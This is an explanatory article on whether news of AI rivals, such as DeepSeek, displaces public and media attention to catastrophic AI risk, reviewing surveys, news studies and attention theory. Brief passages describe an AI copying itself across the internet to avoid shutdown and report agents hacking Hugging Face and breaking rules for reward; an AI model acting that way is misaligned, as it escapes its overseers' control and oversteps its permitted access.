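# How competitive news shocks affect public attention to catastrophic risks from advanced AI

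## What a competitive news shock is, and what it could change

A competitive news shock is a sudden burst of news that a rival company or country has gained ground in artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known case is the alarm of January 2025 over a cheap and capable model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Such news can make AI more dangerous, because developers who believe they are losing have a reason to hurry and spend less on safety. It can also make people talk less about the danger, because journalists, voters and politicians turn to the question of who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build AI far beyond human ability would take time and resources away from safety research and would encourage secrecy, which makes a robust public debate about the risks harder.

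The claim about danger has more support from theory than from data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how news could lead to risk. When a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers respond with their own releases and cut short planned safety evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, also say that the pace of development creates pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing between two firms and a high risk rules it out. If firms act on the risk they perceive, a loss of attention to danger could encourage racing as well as result from it.

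Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired human participants in a simplified race in which each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development every round. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses: players chose Unsafe about as often under the 90% ceiling as under the 60% one, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so (p = 0.002 in the fullest model) and less often when they were ahead. The paper's title overstates the evidence,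 since the effect of race position had p = 0.048 in one version of the model and p = 0.113 in another. Players also bore the risk alone, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

Whether talk of danger becomes rarer is a question about attention, and it takes some definitions to make it answerable.

### Catastrophic risk and present harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the subset that threatens humanity's survival or future. AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse, for example if a person with little training followed a model's guidance to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

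Another route is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Rendall and colleagues imagine a system that spreads copies of itself through the internet so that nobody can switch it off. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they drew on evidence published before December 2025. Rendall and colleagues, writing later, could cite a failure of the same kind, though one far short of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which Rendall and colleagues took as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

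Legislators have set a much lower threshold. SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, also requires the incident to involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the control of its developer or user. A researcher who searches statutes for "catastrophic risk" will therefore find concern about smaller events than most people who warn of AI catastrophe have in mind.

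Harms that AI already does to society, such as bias in police facial recognition, loss of privacy and loss of jobs, are separate from catastrophic risks. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts the aim of SB 53 with more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues leave bias and privacy out of their 2026 edition and put labour market effects in their own category. This distinction does not rank the harms, but it matters here because a newspaper can print more about the harms of AI every year while printing less about catastrophe, and a count of articles on "AI risk" would hide the decline.

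### Competitive news and merely competing news

A large story about something else, such as a war or an election, can push warnings about AI off the front page. This is merely competing news. It adds no information about AI, so the case for caution remains as strong or as weak as it was before.

Competitive news takes up attention, as news of the war does, but because it concerns AI itself, it also changes the subject from the danger of AI to the risk that whoever slows down may lose the lead. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump was asked whether he would support slowing AI development over fears about cybersecurity and safety, and he gave a one-word reason for going on, "China". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace that same week, but he too added that the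 United States could slow down only as far as it could without China catching up. Neither case shows that the danger had been forgotten, but in both, competition with China determined how much caution was acceptable.

One event can be both kinds of news. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a military crisis there would begin as competing news and become competitive news within hours.

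News can also cause a shock when the balance between rivals hardly changes. Huw Roberts's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, compared the alarm over DeepSeek with the American panic after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. He found few meaningful parallels. DeepSeek had made training cheaper, but he saw little evidence that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. If he was right, the alarm was out of proportion to the change in the lead, but it could still have affected public attention.

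### Where to look for attention, and how to count it

The media, the public and the government can each pay attention to a danger, and their attention need not rise and fall together. In the week of Trump's answer, the American public-radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to researchers' warnings that their own technology could kill everyone, but the president focused on something else.

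Policy attention, the time and text that governments and legislatures give to an issue, is easy to miscount. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz announcing a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He wanted to beat China through innovation and to spare developers European-style rules. The hearing adds to the attention Congress gives to AI, but not obviously to the attention it gives to catastrophic risks.

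Salience and concern differ among the public. Salience is how readily people think of an issue without a prompt, and concern is how worried they say they are when asked. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks awareness of the subject, estimates salience by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but treats "technology" as too vague to count. After the summer of 2026, 34% of its 300 respondents counted as aware. Rethink Priorities (2024) put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults in Great Britain. The question prompts people a little by mentioning extinction. It shows which dangers they think of once extinction is the topic, but not whether they ever think about the topic on an ordinary day. The Observatory calls its method rough and puts little weight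 on the 34% alone.

A typical measure of concern is the Pew Research Center's finding, reported in March 2026, that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It is cited in *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The gap between that figure and the Observatory's 34% isn't meaningful, because the two measure different things. A person can worry about AI for years without thinking about it every week. A shock could therefore drive warnings out of the news and lower their salience without changing how concerned people are.

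Volume is the absolute amount of coverage or talk, and share is that amount as a fraction of some total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of newspapers prints 50,000 articles a month and news of a rival triples their coverage of AI.

| | Month before the shock | Month of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Articles on AI | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Articles on catastrophic risk from AI | 100 | 150 |
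| Catastrophic risk as a share of AI articles | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophic risk as a share of all articles | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Readers see 50% more warnings than they did a month earlier, but warnings make up half as large a share of what they read about AI. This table can therefore support both the claim that the shock "crowded out" risk and the claim that it helped. Which claim is right depends on the denominator, so writers on the subject should state theirs.

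Something like this may have happened in Sweden after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish newspaper articles on AI by the kind of risk they raised. Articles on short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition, increased most. Those on long-term risks, such as the claim that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity, increased more modestly. If that increase was also proportionally smaller, long-term risks made up a smaller share of the articles on AI risk, even though more articles covered them.

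### Displacement, reframing and spillover

A competitive news shock could affect attention to catastrophic risk in three ways. One is displacement, in which another story takes the space that coverage of the risk would have had. For example, an editor with space for one AI story might cover a rival's new model and delay or drop a report on a failed safety test. The shock would not have changed the report's meaning if it had run. The amount of displacement depends on what outlets cut to make room for more AI news. If they cut sport and property news, warnings about AI need not lose any coverage.

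Reframing changes what people take an issue to be about. Warnings about AI may then get as much coverage as before but be less persuasive. This usually happens through the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one side must win and makes regulation look like a handicap. In *The Dangerous AI Nonsense That Trump and Biden Fell For*, Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that the real lesson of DeepSeek was that the American approach to AI safety had been largely nonsense. A keyword search would count her article as coverage of AI safety, so a measure of volume would go up, even though she tells readers to set the old concerns aside. Detecting that requires reading the article or coding its argument.

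Spillover works in the opposite direction. New interest in AI also raises interest in its dangers, because some people who start following the race go on to ask what is being built. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reported analysts' warning that the two countries, as they race for supremacy, risk driving humanity "off a cliff". The story would not have existed without the race. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, Thorbecke (2026) argues that as the race speeds up, it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a sideshow. Her column also shows that the three effects are hard to separate in practice. It draws attention to safety, which is spillover, by presenting safety as another front in the race, which is reframing.

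### Telling a shock from a decline already under way

Attention to most issues fades even without a competing story, so a drop after a shock is weak evidence that the shock caused it. Suppose that 160, 140 and 120 articles on catastrophic risk appeared in the three months before a shock, and 100 appeared in the month of the shock. A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 20 articles. But coverage was already falling by 20 articles a month, so the trend alone predicted 100, and these figures show no effect from the shock.

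Much commentary on DeepSeek makes only a before-and-after comparison. The Japan Times (2025), for example, published a piece arguing that the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had turned from safety to opportunity "in the shadow of" DeepSeek's success. The summit did follow that success, but governments settle a summit's name and programme well in advance. News from the fortnight before could hardly have caused the change of name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", which the piece offers as evidence. Talk about existential risk also seems to have cooled earlier. *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter from Air Street Press, treats the cooling as something that had already happened when the repeal of President Biden's order on AI was still a Republican campaign pledge. An investor may have liked that story, so the newsletter is weak evidence of how far the talk had cooled, but it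 is better evidence that people noticed the cooling before they had heard of DeepSeek.

Daily data can provide a better test by showing which event a change in attention followed. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, a huge story that merely competed for attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that broad public attention to the model did not peak until 27 January, and so centres its analysis on that date. A sudden fall in talk of catastrophe on the 20th would point to the inauguration, and a fall on the 27th would point to DeepSeek. Surveys are usually too infrequent for this test. The Existential Risk Observatory asked its question in April 2024 and not again until December 2025, so it would have missed any dip and recovery around the shock.

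If coverage of AI and jobs fell as steeply as coverage of catastrophe, the cause was probably something broader than a new reason to discount catastrophe. If the fall was deepest in the countries and newspapers that covered the rival most, the shock is a more likely cause. The wording of articles is also useful, but only when compared with articles from before the shock. One of the Swedish articles in *Setting the AI Agenda*, which appeared before DeepSeek's rise, already urged investment so that Sweden would not fall behind other countries, and it mentioned no risks. A drop that reverses within weeks suggests that the news only crowded out coverage of catastrophe for a time. A drop that outlasts the news fits reframing better, but it also fits a decline that would have happened anyway, and distinguishing the two requires a long record from before the shock.

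## What the measurements show since 2022

Most surveys of opinion about AI capture a single moment, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. The few questions that pollsters have repeated since 2022 show mixed trends. Americans have become more likely to name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. But their concern about AI ending the human race seems to have fallen between 2023 and late 2024, before most of them had heard of DeepSeek.

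### How many people think of AI unprompted

In five surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same question about three possible causes of human extinction. It recruited about 300 adults for each survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The percentages below come from its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The last two columns compare each change with what chance could produce.

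| Survey | Named AI | Change (points) | Standard error of the change (points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

A standard error is the typical amount by which random sampling moves a result. If a share p of n people name AI, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 2.06 points for 15% of 300 people and 2.47 points for 24%. The standard error of the change between those two surveys is √(2.06² + 2.47²), or 3.2 points. Chance alone seldom produces a change of more than two standard errors. The increase from 12% to 15% may therefore be due to chance, but the two latest increases are hard to attribute to it. The whole increase from 7% to 34% is nearly nine standard errors.

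The Observatory also claims, on weaker evidence, that the curve is steepening. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Both rates depend on the December 2025 survey, so a result that was low by chance that month would have flattened the earlier slope and steepened the later one. The Observatory calls the steepening more speculative than its conclusion that the share rose.

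These calculations assume a random sample, but people choose to join Prolific. If its users follow technology news more closely than other Americans, every figure in the series is too high. A poll from August 2025 suggests this may be the case. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three. Only 16% picked robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. A list should remind people of dangers they would not have thought of, yet the Observatory got 24% four months later without one. The ten other causes on YouGov's list, including asteroids and the death of the bees, may partly explain the difference. Younger people picked AI more often, but the figure was still only 21% among those under 30. The levels in the Observatory's series probably don't apply to the country as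 a whole, but the changes are still informative if Prolific attracts the same kind of people as it did in 2022.

There is also some doubt about what a top-three ranking measures. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result, a reader objected that people may know the argument about AI and still think other dangers more likely. The Observatory agreed but doubted that it mattered much. A related worry is that a frightening story about something else could push AI off people's lists. YouGov asked people in Britain to choose the most likely causes of extinction shortly before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the share choosing climate change went from 42% to 41% and the other causes hardly changed. News about one danger did not displace the rest, at least when people could see the whole list.

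The surveys have a gap between April 2024 and December 2025, so they can't show how DeepSeek affected salience. Even without the gap, surveys of this size would have detected only a large effect. With 300 people in each sample, if 18% of Americans would have named AI in early January 2025, that share would have had to fall by about six points, or a third, for the change to reach two standard errors. Detecting a three-point fall would have required about 1,300 people in each sample.

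### Concern about extinction fell before DeepSeek

The best evidence on the shock comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans in the same words since 2023 how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
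| 5–7 March 2025 | 37% | 1,132 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The first figure comes from a YouGov article on fears of extinction, and the second comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The third comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which summarised a YouGov survey. The other two come from YouGov's March survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a YouGov article (2025).

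Concern was 36% seven weeks before DeepSeek released R1 and 37% about five weeks after attention to the model peaked. The March survey has a margin of error of 4 points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the true change was between a fall of five points and a rise of seven. So the shock didn't cause a collapse in concern that lasted into March, but these surveys would not detect a small fall, or a larger one that reversed within a month.

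The larger change came earlier, when concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, far more than chance would explain. Someone who compared only April 2023 with March 2025 would find a nine-point fall and might attribute it to DeepSeek, but all of that fall happened before R1 was released.

Changes in the questionnaire may have caused some of that decline. The April 2023 poll had only three questions. In March 2025 YouGov asked about extinction after respondents had rated 15 other possible harms, from deepfakes to damage to mental health, and extinction may sound far-fetched by comparison. The first survey also covered all adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens. The last three surveys are the safest to compare, and in those, concern was flat across the shock and then rose six points by June.

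*Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), a survey of 4,890 American adults conducted between July and September 2024, found that worry about the negative effects of AI had increased since the spring of 2023. But YouGov's respondents became less concerned about extinction over roughly the same period. The two findings are compatible if people were worrying more about fraud or jobs and less about extinction.

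Americans' opinion of AI also did not improve over the weeks of the DeepSeek shock. The share telling YouGov that AI would have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, and to 47% by June. The US also changed presidents between December and March, so the rise isn't evidence that DeepSeek alarmed anybody, but it does count against the idea that the news left the public more relaxed about AI.

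Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the steadiest series. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026. Gallup (2026) asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Trust rose gradually from 2023 to reach 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Neither question mentions catastrophe, so views on extinction risk could change greatly without affecting either series.

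YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on* several parts of life reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure doesn't belong in the table above, despite the similar wording, because respondents could have had nuclear weapons in mind.

### Why people can be worried and seldom think about it

The highest recent figure for concern comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September. It found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Comparing this with YouGov's 43% from June 2025 does not show a 30-point rise, because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person can be concerned about that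 while thinking it very unlikely that AI "will cause the end of the human race", as YouGov's question put it.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how concerned they were about being able to afford groceries, and 38% were very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. Those figures are close to Quinnipiac's 38% and 35% for the threat to human survival, yet Americans probably think about the price of food more often than they think about extinction.

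Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from shortly before the summer of 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly, so most of those who ranked it highly must have had another reason, such as jobs. The title's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a top-two list leaves out a voter's third concern, however serious.

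The gap arises because a question about concern names the topic, while an open question leaves respondents to think of it themselves. When the topic is named, people can say they are "somewhat concerned" without being less concerned about anything else, and they can answer from a general feeling about AI, which changes slowly. Their answers to an open question depend more on what they have recently heard. Rethink Priorities, which used an open question in Britain, therefore treats the choice between free recall and ratings as depending on what the researcher wants to know.

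Broad answer options also help keep poll results steady. Someone who was more concerned than excited in 2023 because of spam, and who now fears extinction, would give Pew the same answer both times. On a similarly broad Quinnipiac question, respondents said by 53% to 34% that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March 2026, despite a summer of incidents with AI agents between the two polls.

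AI ranks higher when pollsters ask about the future. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That is several times the 6% in Jain's poll. The two polls covered different countries and people, but the questions also differed. Voters choosing their two top issues today are weighing AI against this month's bills, which respondents looking five years ahead don't have to do.

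Headlines tend to omit these distinctions. Yahoo and YouGov also asked about AI in October 2025, after at least 30 questions on other matters, such as the government shutdown. Android Central's headline, "Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day", presented the answers as a definite prediction, though the article says only that AI will "maybe even one day destroy us all".

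The surveys only partly fit a pattern of steady concern and fluctuating salience. Pew's measure of concern is steady, but YouGov's has moved by ten points. The Observatory's measure of salience has only gone up, though with five surveys in nearly four years, it could have missed several swings.

### The rise of spring 2023

Four events in 2023 did the most to bring the idea of AI catastrophe to a wide public. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Eight days later, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, many leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside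 pandemics and nuclear war.

Of the four events, only GPT-4 and the letter came early enough to have contributed to the rise in awareness that the Observatory measured, from 7% to 12%, which was over by April 2023. The spread of ChatGPT itself could also have contributed. YouGov measured its 46% in April too. Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came between those surveys and the next ones. Over that interval, the Observatory's figure rose by three points, about one standard error, and YouGov's fell by three. Neither American series shows a clear effect from these two warnings, though they may have had a large effect that faded before the next survey.

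AI news may have had a larger effect in Britain. YouGov began asking Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5% chose robots or AI that year. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point increase, which it linked to the arrival of programs like ChatGPT and to headlines about the extinction statement.

Pollsters were reacting to the same news. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults about a pause on 14 April, about three weeks after the letter, and Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,407 people about the extinction statement within four days of its release. As a result, there is good data on the moments of greatest excitement but very little on the quiet months between them. A series that begins in April 2023, like YouGov's, probably starts near a peak, so we should expect some decline afterwards.

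The most detailed study of the news coverage is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI, published by 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers used frame semantics, which treats a word as evoking a scene with roles to fill. "Warning", for example, evokes a scene with a speaker and a topic. A program labelled the scenes in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the scenes connected with danger.

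Danger scenes appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. "Warning" scenes tripled as a share of all scenes. Two coders read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. The rest were neutral or described AI as helping against a danger.

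The volume of AI coverage grew much more than the share of it that used language of danger. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in coverage, but the monthly averages in the body of the paper, 132 articles before and 842 after, give a factor of just over six. Multiplying those averages by the two percentages gives about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before and about 380 after. The number of these articles rose more than sevenfold, although their share of AI coverage grew by less than a fifth.

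Most of this may not have been about catastrophe. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific abuses such as fraud, and secondarily to broad or unspecified threats, whose share of the danger sentences roughly doubled. Their data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement. Because they compare only two periods, they can't separate the effect of the pause letter from that of ChatGPT, and they don't claim that either caused the change.

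The launch of ChatGPT was also a competitive news shock, since a smaller company had suddenly overtaken Google. One sentence in the dataset reports that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. A simple search for "threat" would count that sentence as describing a danger of AI. ChatGPT's launch is the only such shock with a careful before-and-after study of news language, and talk of danger increased in both volume and share. That fits spillover better than displacement. It is doubtful that the result carries over to DeepSeek, because ChatGPT showed most people something they had never seen a machine do, while DeepSeek's main novelty was who had built it and how cheaply.

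### Articles and searches since then

A larger study covers a longer period but gives less information about timing. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. Of 16,312 such articles, 7.24% raised existential risks, a category that included loss of control and AI acting against human interests. "Societal" risks, including economic and political harms, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%.

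The 7.24% is a share of articles about harm and comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers were able to read in full. Paywalls and dead links kept them from reading most of the 163,314 they had identified. GPT-4o sorted the articles, and for some categories more than a third of its labels disagreed with those of the human coders. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), so a count based on a handful of newspapers may depend on which ones it includes.

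Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of articles into one figure, so a surge in mid-2023 followed by a long decline would look the same as steady, low coverage. Their articles end three months before DeepSeek released R1, and those of Ryazanov and colleagues end in May 2023, so neither study can show whether the release crowded out warnings of catastrophe. Testing that would require a monthly count of articles on "existential risk" and "extinction" from a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters, running from well before January 2025 through 2026. Someone would also need to read a sample of the articles, because "extinction" in an article on AI may refer to wildlife.

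Google Trends provides search data for every day, but it gives a term's share of all searches in a place and period, scaled so that the highest point is 100, rather than the number of searches. It also doesn't show who was searching. A search for "AI risk" could come from someone frightened of AI, a student writing an essay or a bank's compliance department.

Google search data can misrepresent public attention, and the summer of 2025 may be an example. On 5 June, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. They stayed high for eight weeks, until 1 August, and the next day returned to the slow growth of earlier months. Nobody seems to have found a convincing cause. One suggestion was a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems, but that opened on 6 June, a day after the rise, and closed in mid-July, about two weeks before the fall. Public interest usually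 fades over days or weeks after a news story. A sudden rise and an equally sudden fall eight weeks later look more like automated searches or a change in how Google processes its data, though there is no proof of either.

That plateau in searches probably doesn't reflect rising public concern, because it ended overnight on 2 August, and a more worried public would be unlikely to calm down in a day. It therefore does little to confirm YouGov's June 2025 survey, which happened to fall in the middle of the plateau and found concern about extinction six points higher than in March.

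## Why attention to any issue rises and falls

None of the surveys and news studies since 2022 can show whether news about DeepSeek briefly drew public attention away from AI catastrophe, so the best clues come from research on other issues. Social scientists have studied for half a century why the public becomes concerned about a problem and then loses interest, and a few have measured how much attention one big story takes from others.

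### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In the best-known account, *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention rarely stays on a domestic problem for long, even if the problem is important and unsolved.

He divided the process into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public becomes aware of the problem, often after dramatic events, and is very confident that society can fix it quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise what sacrifices a solution would require, often from themselves, because many problems stem from arrangements that benefit millions. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some suppress the thought because they find it threatening, and others get bored.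 By this time another problem has usually reached alarmed discovery and has the advantage of novelty. In the post-problem stage, interest returns only occasionally, but it stays higher on average than before the discovery, and the agencies that governments created in the meantime usually survive.

News of a rival could affect this cycle at two points. It is a newer story, so it can draw people away from a problem that already bores them. It also makes caution look like a bigger sacrifice, since slowing down might now mean losing the lead over China as well as some profit and convenience. That would bring on the third stage sooner, even among people who were still paying attention.

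Part of AI's history fits this pattern. Experts worried before the public did, and the alarm of spring 2023 followed a series of dramatic events. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race then fell by ten percentage points. But concern rose again in 2025, and the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose throughout this period.

The cycle fits AI badly in other ways. Downs thought a problem was usually far worse before the public noticed it than afterwards, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition. AI models become more capable while the public is watching, and each release can renew the alarm. Downs also expected the cycle mainly where a minority suffers much more than the majority. An AI catastrophe would harm the majority too, and it has no victims until it happens. Another of his conditions was that a majority or a powerful minority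 benefits from the arrangements behind the problem, which is plainly true of AI. The last was that the problem has no exciting qualities, or has lost them. Films can make extinction exciting, but news crews covering the risk have little to film.

Downs's theory at least gives a reason to care about timing. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory, found that government organisational activity peaks with public concern or just afterwards. A shock that cut short a peak of concern might therefore do more harm than one that arrived in a quiet year. Public concern about most issues eventually falls from its peak. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, notes that only the economy remains a constant concern in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problems.

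### Public arenas with limited room

Downs described a single public that gets bored. In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk looked instead at the places where problems compete for attention, such as newspapers and legislatures, which they called public arenas. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can take up at once, and a problem needs continuing drama to keep its place. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another. For example, a newspaper investigation can prompt a legislative hearing, which gives newspapers another story.

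The result is a hierarchy of problems, summarised by Geels and Penna in a passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep promoting them, and most stay on the margins. Problems can move up, as global warming did. Warnings about it attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the American summer of 1988 gave scientists a dramatic event to refer to.

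AI catastrophe was in the middle group in the years around the DeepSeek news. Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, but a community of researchers and campaigners worked on the danger full time. These people keep working when the news changes, so the subject is unlikely to disappear completely.

The assumption of limited room holds better in some places than others. A half-hour television bulletin can't grow, and a congressional committee has only so many days for hearings. News websites and podcasts can add stories about AI without dropping others, and coverage of AI grew about sixfold after ChatGPT came out. If rival news displaces warnings about AI, it should displace the most on front pages, in broadcasts and in hearings, and the least online.

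Hilgartner and Bosk's account also works best for problems that are clearly separate, such as crime and pollution. Catastrophic risk and the race with China concern the same technology, and one article can cover both, so news of the race can increase attention to catastrophic risk as well as reduce it.

### What the Olympics cost disaster victims

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which brought relief.

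*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this was a coincidence, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10% of the disasters appeared on the American networks' evening news, and 19% received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the government agency usually first on the scene.

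Simply comparing disasters with and without coverage would mislead, because the worst disasters attract both cameras and relief. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed coverage without changing how much help people needed. They used the dates of the Olympic Games, and a measure they called news pressure: the minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Their method, instrumental variables, has two steps:

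- coverage = β₁ × news pressure + β₂ × Olympics + controls
- relief = α × coverage + controls

The second step uses only the differences in coverage that the first step predicts, so α estimates how coverage itself affects the chance of relief. The controls include the country, year, month and type of disaster.

An extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top three stories, which is two standard deviations, lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Since only about one disaster in ten got any coverage, 4 points is a large drop. The Olympics lowered the chance of coverage by about 5 points and of relief by about 6. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post about the study, reports that a disaster when news pressure was highest needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one when it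 was lowest.

Dividing the effect on relief by the effect on coverage gives α, the effect of coverage on the chance of relief. For news pressure, α is about 0.75, so coverage would raise the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. For the Olympics alone, Eisensee and Strömberg got 1.1, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by 110 points. The estimate may be imprecise, or the Games may have distracted officials as well as editors. The effect on relief was equally strong without the four most political summer Games, which makes political distraction less likely. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated α at 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

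That large effect applies only to marginal disasters, those that would make the news in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief whatever else was on television. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

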